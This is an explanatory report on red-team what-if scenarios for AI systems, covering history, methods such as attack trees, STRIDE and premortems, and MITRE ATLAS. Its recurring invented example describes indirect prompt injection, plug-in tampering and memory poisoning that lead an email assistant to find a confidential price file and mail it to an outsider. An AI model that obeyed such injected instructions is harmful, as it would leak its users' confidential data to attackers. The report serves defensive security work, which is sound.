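# Using red-team what-if scenarios to defend AI systems

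## What red teaming is and what a what-if scenario contains

A red team is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, thinking and acting as a real attacker would. A blue team monitors and defends that system. Armies and intelligence services have used red teams for decades, and computer security specialists adopted them later. AI developers now use them on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

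Red teams do much of their thinking through what-if scenarios. A what-if scenario is a concrete account of who might attack a system, by what steps, through which weakness and with what harm. The red team writes it before anyone has carried out the attack. Defenders want these accounts because at every step they can watch for the attacker or obstruct the attack.

### From war games to computer security

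Red teaming takes its colour from Kriegsspiel ("war game"), a board game developed by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son and used to train Prussian officers in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the convention from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran military simulations for the US government in which the red side's job was to play the Soviet Union well.

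After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the intelligence failures over Iraq, the US Army gave the term a second meaning. It founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach officers to find the flaws in their own side's thinking. The school's *Red Team Handbook* opens by describing a meeting where planners with similar training agree on what they believe the leader wants and nobody junior speaks up. The plan then fails. In this account, red teaming means using structured techniques to challenge assumptions and develop alternatives the group had not seen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) still defines the practice similarly, as independent challenge to an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions.

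Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, reports, citing Forbes, that the Army withdrew the American school's funding in October 2021 and spent the $2.5 million on other priorities. Oren dates the school's first red-team teaching to 2004, though the school's own handbook gives 2005 as its founding year. He wants trained red teams back, down to battalion level, and complains that the services too often use them only to portray the enemy in war games.

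Computer security mostly adopted the form of red teaming in which a team plays the enemy. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. After 2001 the field moved beyond isolated penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a computer system. Red teams also began to test building locks, deceive staff and check whether the defenders noticed.

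Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fool a classifier. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that have since made red teaming a key part of model evaluation.

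### The dispute over what AI red teaming is

Red teaming has historically meant either questioning the assumptions behind a plan, ideally before anyone builds anything, or attacking a finished system to see what breaks. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies still attack finished systems but no longer question the assumptions behind them. A company trains a model and hands it to testers, who collect inputs that make it misbehave. By then the company has already decided whether the job needed AI at all, what data the system can access and what it must never be able to do.

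Their remedy is to start red teaming much earlier. They list seven stages at which a red team should ask questions (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and call this macro-level red teaming. They call the familiar probing of a model micro-level red teaming, and say that findings at each level should redirect the work at the other. They also want lawyers, managers and subject experts on the team, because engineers who can find a flaw in a model may know little about the office where people will use it.

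This is a position paper, and its evidence for the narrowing is mostly other people's criticism rather than a survey of what companies do. That criticism is widespread. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* says current work covers "narrow slices of AI risk", meaning risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have already caused public controversy. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation, although practitioners seem to share the aim of covering as many of a system's possible harms as they can.

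*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team attacked whole applications, including the databases, filters and cloud services around the model. The complaint that AI red teams look only at models is therefore too broad. The complaint that they arrive late is harder to dismiss, because Microsoft's team describes testing models and products rather than plans.

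Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* but reach a different conclusion. They argue that red teaming is defined by imitating a real adversary, and that AI red teams do this badly. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported the early stages of a normal security engagement, such as agreeing goals with the owner or scanning the system for weak points, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since companies need not publish what their red teams do, but a gap this complete in both sets of papers is hard to attribute to chance.

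One proposal is to treat AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming. An AI red team would then begin with a threat model, a written statement of what the system's owner wants to protect, from whom, and what those attackers can do. The team would also agree with the owner on rules of engagement, which set what the testers may touch and how they report their findings. Cyber red teams would learn how AI models fail.

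Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view. Some researchers hold that AI is fundamentally different from other software, that it needs its own centres for reporting flaws and its own bounty programmes, and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. This view has some basis, since programmers can often repair an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code, while many of the best-known flaws in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues answer that cybersecurity has dealt with such problems before. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix either, so engineers block particular exploits, make attacks harder and add further layers of defence.

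Their main argument is simpler: attackers take the easiest way in and do not care which component contains the AI. This seems right for theft and fraud, but the argument is weaker where there is no attacker to emulate, as when Microsoft's team tested how a chatbot responds to a person in distress. Majumdar and colleagues, who themselves want to borrow a good deal from cybersecurity, concede that its methods may not carry over to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic.

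### What separates a scenario from a test question or a list of flaws

For someone defending a system against deliberate attack, the two ideas are closer than the dispute suggests. The Army school taught a technique called What If Analysis, adopted from the intelligence analysts Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, that begins by questioning assumptions and ends with a list of warning signs a blue team can use. The group states what everybody expects to happen. It then picks an outcome too important to dismiss, assumes it has already happened, and works backward to what must have happened at each stage. There is often more than one plausible route, and for each one the group lists "observable signposts", signs that the event is beginning, which somebody checks for from then on.

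People writing what-if scenarios deliberately set aside the question of how likely each event is. This helps in a meeting where one confident person would otherwise end the discussion by saying "nobody would bother". But someone must later decide which of the imagined events deserve money and time.

Microsoft's red team also works backward. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with a possible real-world harm and then outlining the ways an adversary could cause it. Each way is an attack path, the ordered steps from an attacker's first access to the harm.

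Unlike a red team exercise, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items scored the same way for every model, which makes models easy to compare. A benchmark might measure how often a model refuses to write a fraudulent email, but the score would be the same wherever the model is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a model that could be used either for creative writing or for summarising patient records, where the same error could do far more damage. They add that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already defined, whereas a red team can find new ones.

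Automation has blurred the line between red teaming and benchmarking. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model generates attacks, the target responds and a third model judges the responses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that this process looks a lot like a benchmark when run thousands of times, and proposes tying any resulting number to a probabilistic threat model. Readers of a red-team report can apply a rougher version of this test by checking which attacker, deployed system and harm the number refers to. If the report doesn't specify these, the result is closer to a benchmark score.

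A list of vulnerabilities falls short in another way, because an entry such as "The assistant can send mail to any address" describes only the system. That ability might be harmless, and plenty of mail programs share it. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *threat scenario* as a set of separate threat events with a source that causes them and a partial order in time. The order is partial because some steps can happen in either order while others can't. A thief can study the staff directory before or after renting a server, but must find a document before copying it.

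Minor flaws can also become a serious attack when an attacker exploits them in the right order. In one operation, Microsoft's team got an AI application to reveal the names of its internal functions, then used hidden instructions to make it write a script that called those functions, and finally ran the script to extract private user data. A list of the separate flaws would not show that they could be combined this way.

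### The parts of a scenario, filled in for a mail assistant

In a made-up example, a company has 400 employees and receives about 8,000 emails a day from outside. Each employee has an email assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads the employee's mailbox, searches company files with the employee's permissions, and can send email from the employee's address. It counts as an agent because it uses tools and takes actions.

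A fraudster outside the company wants one confidential file, the price calculation for a bid that the company will submit next month. The fraudster has no password and no accomplice inside, and can do only one thing, which is to send mail. The attack path has five steps:

1. The fraudster sends an employee an ordinary-looking mail that also contains hidden instructions for the assistant.
2. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and the assistant reads the fraudster's text along with the rest.
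3. The assistant follows the hidden instructions as if they came from the employee, and searches the company's files for the price calculation.
4. The assistant mails the file to an address that the fraudster controls.
5. The fraudster sells the prices to a competing bidder.

The first three steps use indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system then follows them. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection.

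Bullwinkel and colleagues use a uniform scheme to describe such attacks. It grew out of more than 80 operations covering over 100 products and has five main parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The complete model or application under test | The language model together with its mailbox access, file search and ability to send mail |
| Actor | The person whom the red team imitates | An outside fraudster who can only send mail |
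| Tactics and techniques | The stages of the attack, and the method at each stage | Entry by indirect prompt injection; collection through the assistant's file search; removal by outgoing mail |
| Weakness | Whatever makes the attack possible | The model does not reliably tell the employee's instructions from text it reads; the search reaches every file the employee may open; outgoing mail needs no confirmation |
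| Impact | The harm that follows | A competitor learns the prices and the company loses the contract |

Under tactics and techniques, the scheme also includes the procedure, which is the exact steps needed to reproduce the attack. Where possible, Microsoft's team matches techniques to entries in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques, cases and countermeasures for AI systems. The actor need not be hostile. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to send a customer "the latest version", and the assistant might attach the price calculation by mistake. The impact would be much the same as if a fraudster had obtained it.

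Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a mail assistant that can only summarise. A scammer's hidden instructions make it display a malicious link, which does harm only if the user clicks it. This report's invented assistant can send mail, so an attack on it can do harm without any mistake by the user.

Only one of the three weaknesses in the table, the confusion between instructions and text, is in the model. The reach of the search and the unconfirmed outgoing mail are decisions about permissions, and a team that tested only the model would miss both. The red teams favored by each side of the dispute would help here. A cyber red team would routinely examine the permissions. The kind of red team that Majumdar and colleagues want would have asked, before anyone wrote any code, whether the assistant needed to send mail outside the company at all.

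The scheme doesn't cover how likely the attack is or what a defender would see while it happens. What If Analysis fills the second gap with signposts. In this case, one signpost would be an assistant searching for the price calculation when its user had asked only for a summary. Bullwinkel and colleagues invite other teams to use the parts of the scheme they need and to build further tools around them.

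### The order of work

A scenario on paper protects nothing. The work that makes it useful has six steps: generate, choose, test, monitor, harden and check.

The red team first generates many scenarios, including the fraudster's mail. The company can't pursue them all, so it chooses among them. It may favour scenarios that run through a choke point, a step that many attack paths share, because blocking that step stops all of those paths. For example, if every way of stealing a file through the assistant ends with a mail to an outside address, sending that mail is a choke point.

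Testing shows whether the attacker's path works. Staff can talk it through in a tabletop exercise, which is a discussion of an invented incident that touches no live system. Testers can also carry out the attacker's steps against the real assistant or a copy under agreed rules, which is called adversary emulation. An attack may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so testers repeat it and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a defined test that achieve the attacker's goal. If the file leaks in 10 of 50 attempts, the rate is 20 percent.

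Monitoring depends on telemetry, the records that a system keeps of its inputs, tool calls and actions. The blue team writes detection rules, which check the telemetry for signs of an attack and raise an alert if there are any. Hardening means changing the system so that a step in the attack fails or does less harm, for instance by making the employee confirm any email that sends an attachment outside the company. At Microsoft, product teams make these changes, and the red team only identifies the risks. With that division, a finding can easily be reported but never fixed, and Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless somebody tracks each finding through to a verified fix.

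Checking is the last step, and it recurs after every change to the system. A regression test repeats the attack to show that a fixed problem has not returned, but it won't find a new one. If the company later lets the assistant read calendar invitations, the fraudster gains a second way in, and the red team has to generate scenarios again.

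## Generating attack scenarios

A red team that simply brainstorms mostly writes down attacks its members have already seen. A more deliberate method starts from a specific point, such as the harm, the attacker or a diagram of the system. That starting point largely determines which attacks the team finds.

### Starting from the harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend working backward from a possible harm because the findings are then more likely to matter in the real world. They identify harms by asking what the AI system can do and where people use it. For the mail assistant, a team might list a competitor reading the bid price, or a customer receiving a false invoice under an employee's name.

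The team then takes one harm and works backward, asking at each step what must have happened just before. If a competitor has a company's price file, the file must have left the company. The company's AI assistant can send email, so it may have sent the file. Before that, it would have had to find the file, and before that, it would have needed an instruction to look for it. The team stops when it reaches a step an outsider can take without help, which here is sending an email.

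Knowing a model's abilities helps a red team choose which attacks to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can often decode text in unusual encodings, which gives an attacker a way to disguise instructions. A small model may be unable to decode the same text, so testing it for that attack would probably waste time. Among Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, a useful ability that may also make it easier for an attacker to get around their safety training.

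This method needs somebody who knows which losses would hurt the company most, since an engineer might never think of a bid calculation. It misses any harm that nobody lists. For example, a team focused on confidential files might not consider that the fraudster could also use the assistant to send scam mail to the company's customers.

Some evidence suggests that thinking about harm early changes what people find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Analysts who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last, and they wrote more detailed attack scenarios. The latter group finished early and found more medium- and low-priority threats. Tuma and colleagues found no difference in productivity, so the benefit seems to be in which threats people find rather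 than how fast they find them. One case study can't settle the matter, but the result is consistent with Microsoft's advice.

### Starting from the attacker

*How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes how Google's AI red team starts by defining who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. The attacker might be a government hacker, a criminal, an activist or a malicious employee. The team then works out what the attacker might target and which steps would succeed.

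The team checks its ideas against recent research, reports from Google's threat intelligence staff and a survey of where Google is adding AI to its products. It needs all three because it has few real attacks to study, unlike a team defending an ordinary network, which can study years of past break-ins. Fabian and Rosenblatt wrote in March 2026 that real attacks on AI systems were still rare.

For the mail assistant, the method might produce three attackers:

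- The fraudster can only send mail to the company.
- A programmer works for the firm that makes one of the assistant's plug-ins, which are small add-on programs that give it extra abilities, such as booking meeting rooms.
- An employee is about to join a competitor and already has a password.

The employee can ask the assistant to collect every pricing document he has permission to open, which would have taken him days by hand. He doesn't need hidden instructions to do this, so a team that thinks of AI attacks only as prompt injection would miss this one.

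The attackers should also be believable. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Apruzzese and colleagues' study of 100 web pages that apparently got past an AI filter for fraudulent sites. The fraudsters used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo, whereas most academic research concerns mathematically sophisticated attacks. Fabian and Rosenblatt agree with Sinha and colleagues that attackers take the easiest way in, so a good scenario may combine an ordinary computer break-in with an attack on the AI.

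A team that starts from an attacker will miss harm that nobody intends, such as when an employee asks for "the latest version" of a file and sends a customer the wrong one. This approach also depends on the team's judgement about who would bother to attack.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) offers weak support for naming attackers. Practitioners rated three threat-modelling methods on systems that contain generative AI. The two methods that explicitly cover attackers scored slightly higher for finding relevant threats and for raising issues the practitioners would otherwise have overlooked. But those two methods also came with more detailed catalogues of threats, which could explain the difference equally well. The scores are also practitioners' opinions, not counts of threats found.

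### Drawing the paths as an attack tree

Several attackers may want the same file, so a red team soon has many overlapping attack paths. An attack tree, a technique popularised by the security writer Bruce Schneier in 1999, puts them in one diagram. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the analyst writes what must happen to reach it underneath. Some branches are alternatives, of which the attacker needs only one, and others are required together. The analyst keeps dividing each branch until it ends in an action that somebody could take.

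A tree for the theft of the price calculation could look like this:

- Goal: an outsider obtains the price calculation. The outsider needs all three of the steps below.
  - Step 1: the assistant follows the outsider's instructions. Any one of three routes is enough.
    - Hostile mail: the outsider sends a mail with hidden instructions, and an employee asks the assistant to summarise it.
    - Tampered plug-in: the outsider alters a plug-in at the firm that makes it, the company installs the new version, and the assistant reads instructions in the text that the plug-in returns.
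    - Planted memory: the outsider gets a false entry into the notes that the assistant keeps between sessions, and the assistant retrieves it during a later task.
  - Step 2: the assistant searches the company's files and finds the price calculation.
  - Step 3: the assistant mails the file to the outsider's address.

All three attack paths in the tree end with finding the file and sending it out. Those two steps are choke points, because blocking either one stops all three paths. Blocking hostile email would stop only one path, or perhaps two, since the outsider might use an email to plant the false memory.

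The paths require attackers with different access. A fraudster who can only send mail cannot alter a plug-in, but a programmer at the plug-in's maker can. The paths also differ in how quickly they cause harm. A hostile mail does its damage on the morning the employee asks for a summary, while a false memory might lie unused for weeks. An investigator who then checks only the mail from the day of the damage will not find the cause.

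Adding an alternative can multiply the number of paths. If the assistant could also share a file through a web link, Step 3 would have two routes and the tree would contain 3 × 2 = 6 paths. Blocking outgoing mail would then stop only three of them. An apparent choke point may therefore miss some attacks, because the tree includes only the routes somebody thought of.

Attack trees are well suited to working back from harm. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) first assesses what damage an agent could do to the things its owner values, then uses trees to find how an attacker could cause that damage. It demonstrates this on a personal assistant built with OpenClaw, an AI agent system. The trees also include likelihood estimates, which help a team choose among scenarios.

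### Asking fixed questions about every part of the system

A team can instead go through a diagram of the system and ask the same questions about each part. The best-known set of questions is STRIDE, developed at Microsoft and named after the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Kind of threat | What the attacker does | A question about the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another user or program | Could the assistant take an outsider's text for the employee's request? |
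| Tampering | Changes data or software without permission | Could an outsider change the assistant's memory? |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Could an employee who leaked a file blame the assistant? |
| Information disclosure | Obtains private information | Could a search return files that the task does not need? |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | Could a flood of long mails stop the assistant from working? |
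| Elevation of privilege | Gains access that the system normally protects | Could an outsider reach, through the assistant, files that only the employee may open? |

The analyst first draws a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system. Its elements are people and organisations outside the system, running programs, data stores, and the flows between them. The analyst also writes down assumptions, for example that nobody outside the company can read its internal network traffic.

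The questions that apply depend on the element. The analyst considers only spoofing and repudiation for outside people, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for stores and flows. For programs, the analyst asks all six questions.

Suppose the diagram of the mail assistant shows two outside parties (the employee and the outside correspondent), two programs (the assistant and a plug-in), three stores (the mailbox, the company files and the memory) and ten flows. The analyst must consider (2 × 2) + (2 × 6) + (3 × 3) + (10 × 3) = 55 combinations. For each, the analyst consults a checklist of known threats, drops those that the assumptions rule out and writes up the rest.

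Asking about each element separately is tedious, but it makes people look where they otherwise wouldn't. A team focused on the theft of the bid price would probably never ask whether a guilty employee could blame the assistant. The weakness is that each question covers one element, while an attack passes through several. Someone still has to connect the separate entries about the mailbox, the memory and the file search into an attack path.

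The questions also predate the technology. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile mail arrives exactly as its sender wrote it, so an analyst who asks whether anyone has tampered with it will correctly answer no. The spoofing question in the table points to the attack only because someone who knows how language models fail worded it that way. This may be why the practitioners in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* rated highest the method whose catalogue included threats specific to generative AI.

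### How much people find with STRIDE

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured which threats 57 master's students found with STRIDE. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers that had no security controls yet. They attended three lectures, worked through a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish. Two of the researchers independently checked every threat the teams reported and disagreed on fewer than 4 percent.

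On average, teams reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. Average precision (the share of reported threats that were correct) was 0.81, but average recall (the share of existing threats that a team found) was only 0.36. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 when the time spent writing them up is included.

In the third year, another 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system with login and permission controls. The teams had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31, and found 0.5 threats per hour. With only four teams, the drop in speed could be due to chance.

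Suppose the mail assistant has 50 threats of the kind STRIDE covers. A team that matched the averages from the first two years would find 18 of them and miss 32, and it would also report about 4 incorrect ones. Finding and writing up the 18 would take about 20 hours. With a second team, the two would together find about 59 percent of the threats if their oversights were independent, but the share would probably be lower because teams with the same training probably overlook many of the same things.

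Results varied widely around the average. One team found 53 of 55 threats and another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. Students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

The students were beginners, so an experienced team might do better. But the scoring was generous in one respect, because Scandariato and colleagues counted overlooked threats against the same published checklist that the students had to use. The students still missed nearly two-thirds of its entries. A threat had to match an entry on the checklist to count as correct, so a new one would have counted as incorrect. The study therefore cannot show how well STRIDE helps people imagine attacks on AI systems that are not yet on any checklist.

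The study was also descriptive and had no comparison group, so it does not show that the students would have done better with another method or with none. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports similar values for one variant but states that the conditions differed too much for a direct comparison.

Even so, the exercise seems to have improved the students' plans. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams assumed that a login existed, although the researchers had asked them to specify it. Afterwards they required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious login attempts.

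### Assuming that the project has already failed

In a premortem, a group imagines that its project has failed and explains why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) made the technique popular among managers. The leader describes the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person separately writes down every reason they can think of. The group then goes round the table, taking one reason from each person until the lists run out. Finally, the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

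What If Analysis and premortems both assume that an imagined event has happened, but in a premortem people also write privately before anyone speaks. This matters when people know about a problem but would rather not raise it. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent member of a military software project said that the program would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it.

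At the company with the mail assistant, the leader might announce that a competitor has won next month's bid with a suspiciously well-judged price. Participants may know relevant facts that are unlikely to appear on a system diagram. For example, someone from sales may know that staff leave price calculations in a shared folder, and someone in IT may know that nobody reviews updates to plug-ins.

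Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. *The premortem*, a chapter on Jason Collins's website, points out that the experiment did not assess the quality of the reasons. Klein's article nevertheless cites the experiment as showing a better ability to "correctly identify" reasons, and enthusiasts often claim that imagining failure makes people 30 percent better at finding its causes. A red team that gets 13 ideas instead of 10 has gained little if the extra three are not useful.

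In a later experiment described in *The premortem*, Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 university students evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing its drawbacks, with or without its advantages.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing what a red team needs. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six people and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Experts who did not know which technique a team had used then scored the results. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting the unexpected problems from the historical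 project behind the exercise. Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of its hypothesis tests, which suggests that the premortem did not do better in every test.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but they also made people more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. People who did a premortem were no more likely to take action to improve their results.

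None of these experiments involved a deliberate attacker, so their relevance to red teaming is indirect. But a security team might make the same excuse, because "a very skilled hacker got in" is more comfortable to write than "we let the assistant search every file and never asked why". A leader could counter this by requiring each reason to include a decision the company made. A premortem also rarely lays out the steps of an attack in order, so someone must still turn the better reasons into attack paths.

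### Listing how each component can fail

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail and how each failure would affect the rest. For the mail assistant, one entry might record that the memory keeps a false note, so the assistant gives wrong answers for weeks. Another might record that the file search returns too much, so confidential text ends up in an ordinary summary.

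The method needs people who understand every component. It doesn't assume an attacker, so it would catch the employee's accidental leak. But people who examine one failure at a time can miss an attack that needs two. For example, a false note in memory and outgoing mail sent without confirmation may each seem minor, but an attacker could combine them.

In 2025 Microsoft published a taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents that can supply many of the rows. Microsoft's red team started with failures from its own tests of the company's agents, not just a list of an agent's parts. Other groups in the company checked and refined the catalogue, and the red team then interviewed outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from older ones that matter more in agents. It also describes the effects of each failure.

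Microsoft suggests using the taxonomy to generate complete attack paths, and gives an example in which an attacker corrupts an agent's memory and uses it to extract data, similar to the planted-memory route in the tree above. A team that starts with a list like this benefits from attacks other people have already worked through, but risks not looking for attacks that aren't on the list.

### Asking language models for scenarios

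Language models can produce scenarios far faster than a room of people. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* announced two free tools. One of them, Clarity, asks a development team questions about what it plans to build. Several AI "thinkers" separately examine the plan for failures, each from a different angle, such as security, human error or day-to-day operation. The team then reviews the results with Clarity, grouping related failures, tracing their causes and effects, and deciding how to handle them.

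Clarity saves the analysis as text files alongside the program's code. If the team later changes its description of the problem, Clarity prompts the team to review the failures it listed. For example, if the team decided to add calendar invitations to the mail assistant, it could reopen the analysis before anyone builds the feature.

This is a sensible way to organise the work, but Microsoft's announcement contains no test of whether the thinkers find more real threats than people do. Other researchers have tested parts of that question.

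Models often know many attack techniques but cannot put them in a workable order. *GARAGE* (2026) describes a scoring system that penalises this by failing any impossible step and every step after it. Suppose a model writes a five-step attack on the mail assistant, and the third step uses a payroll database that the assistant can't reach. The last two steps might be reasonable on their own, but only the first two count, so the path gets 2/5 × 60 = 24 of the 60 points available for completeness. *GARAGE* reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, commonly score high for knowledge and low for feasibility.

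*SynAT* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds attack trees from online discussions. Security analysts accepted 102 of 121 trees (84 percent). They rejected 13 because the technology company Huawei already had them in its database and 6 because they were hard to understand. This result is encouraging, although an analyst can accept a tree without anyone having carried out the attack.

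*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a model on published research about attacks on self-driving vehicles. From every paper, the model produced a chain from the attack to an error in the vehicle and then to its consequences. It also proposed stronger attacks. The researchers typically judged 80 to 100 percent of these valid, though some counts were as small as three out of four. The model was much worse at catching human mistakes, and the researchers recommend treating its output as a first draft for an expert to check. They judged the results themselves, and the model had a research paper to work from, which a team with a new product would not have.

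In other tests, models also do the judging. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that writes attack trees, which a panel of language models scored on 16 measures. A separate judge from another model family came within one grade of the panel on 97.6 percent of the ratings. The judges were fairly consistent, but *ThreatForest* acknowledges that they could still share a blind spot and that the models can invent threats that do not apply to the system being analyzed.

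Some studies that appear relevant only tested whether models can classify threats. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reports that the best of five models assigned threats in 5G phone networks to STRIDE's categories with 72 percent accuracy. It used models that their makers have since replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy tested eight models in 52 configurations and found that larger models usually did better, but not consistently or well enough to be reliable. A model that mislabels the threats it is given might still be good at suggesting new ones.

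None of these tests compared a team using a model with a similar team working without one, the comparison that would most help a company decide whether to rely on Clarity. Until someone does, it seems wise to have people write their own scenarios before using a model to look for gaps, so that its suggestions don't narrow their thinking from the start.

### Recognising a poor scenario

Whichever method a team uses, some of the scenarios it writes will be useless. For example, "Hackers could use prompt injection to make the assistant leak confidential data" is true but too vague to be much use. It does not identify the attacker, so a tester can't tell whether to start with a password or only an email address. It has no ordered steps, so an engineer can't tell which step to block. It also describes nothing that a defender could observe.

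Scandariato and colleagues found the same fault in their students' work. Repudiation was the category with the most errors, and many of the incorrect threats in it were too vague for the researchers to judge or had steps that did not show the attack was feasible. The students had used a template with a space for how someone might prevent or detect each threat, so a good template evidently isn't enough to prevent these errors.

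The fraudster's five-step path to the price calculation is a usable version of the same entry. A blue team can look for the search that the employee never asked for and for an email to an address the company has never written to before.

Detail can also make a bad scenario look convincing. If a fraudster who was never given the ability to alter plug-ins suddenly alters one, the attack path fails at that step, however carefully the author describes the rest. Reviewers can catch this only if the author lists the attacker's abilities. They should check each step against that list and against what the assistant can access.

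Scenario authors should also ask the blue team which record would show each step. Sometimes no record will exist, perhaps because the assistant doesn't log what it adds to its memory. Authors should then keep the scenario and note the missing record at that step, because the blue team will need it to detect the attack.

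## Choosing which scenarios deserve work

A red team that has used several of these methods may have sixty scenarios for one assistant and time to test ten. Before estimating likelihood, the team can discard any scenario that needs an ability the attacker doesn't have and merge scenarios that differ only in which file the attacker steals. It then has to judge how likely each remaining attack is and how much harm it would do. It also helps to know which steps the attacks share, because blocking a shared step may stop several of them.

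In ordinary computer security, a team can start by counting real attacks. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) sorts 333 attack techniques into three priority tiers for hospitals. A technique goes in the top tier if at least ten of the entities in the data use it. The threshold drops to six if defenders have at most two kinds of records that could reveal the technique, because attacks that are hard to see deserve earlier attention. Any technique linked to a flaw that ransomware gangs exploit also goes in the top tier. Other techniques with three to nine users go in the middle tier, and the rest go in the bottom one.

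Red teams for AI systems can borrow the idea of ranking hard-to-detect attacks higher, but they have far fewer real attacks to count. Their main public source for these attacks is MITRE ATLAS.

### What MITRE ATLAS contains

MITRE is a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, it began the catalogue with Microsoft and other contributors in 2020 and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. It copied the structure of ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers and networks. ATLAS has four main kinds of entry:

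- A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as collecting data or getting it out of the company.
- A technique is a way of achieving it. Making an agent send data out with its own tools is one example.
- A case study describes a documented attack or demonstration as a sequence of techniques.
- A mitigation is a countermeasure, which MITRE links to the techniques it should make harder.

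In 2020, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that approved requests for cloud computing resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, looked for requests that the copy judged wrongly, and then got the real model to approve them when it should have refused.

CyberDefenders counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release of ATLAS. With sub-techniques, which are more specific versions of techniques, the number of techniques is about 170. EC-Council, an organisation that certifies security staff, gives the same totals and also counts 35 mitigations. ATLAS took 14 of its tactics from ATT&CK, and the other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

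These numbers go out of date quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. A team should therefore record which release it used, so that later readers can tell whether the team overlooked a technique or the release did not yet include it. The team should also search ATT&CK, because its October 2026 version added techniques that target or use AI (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

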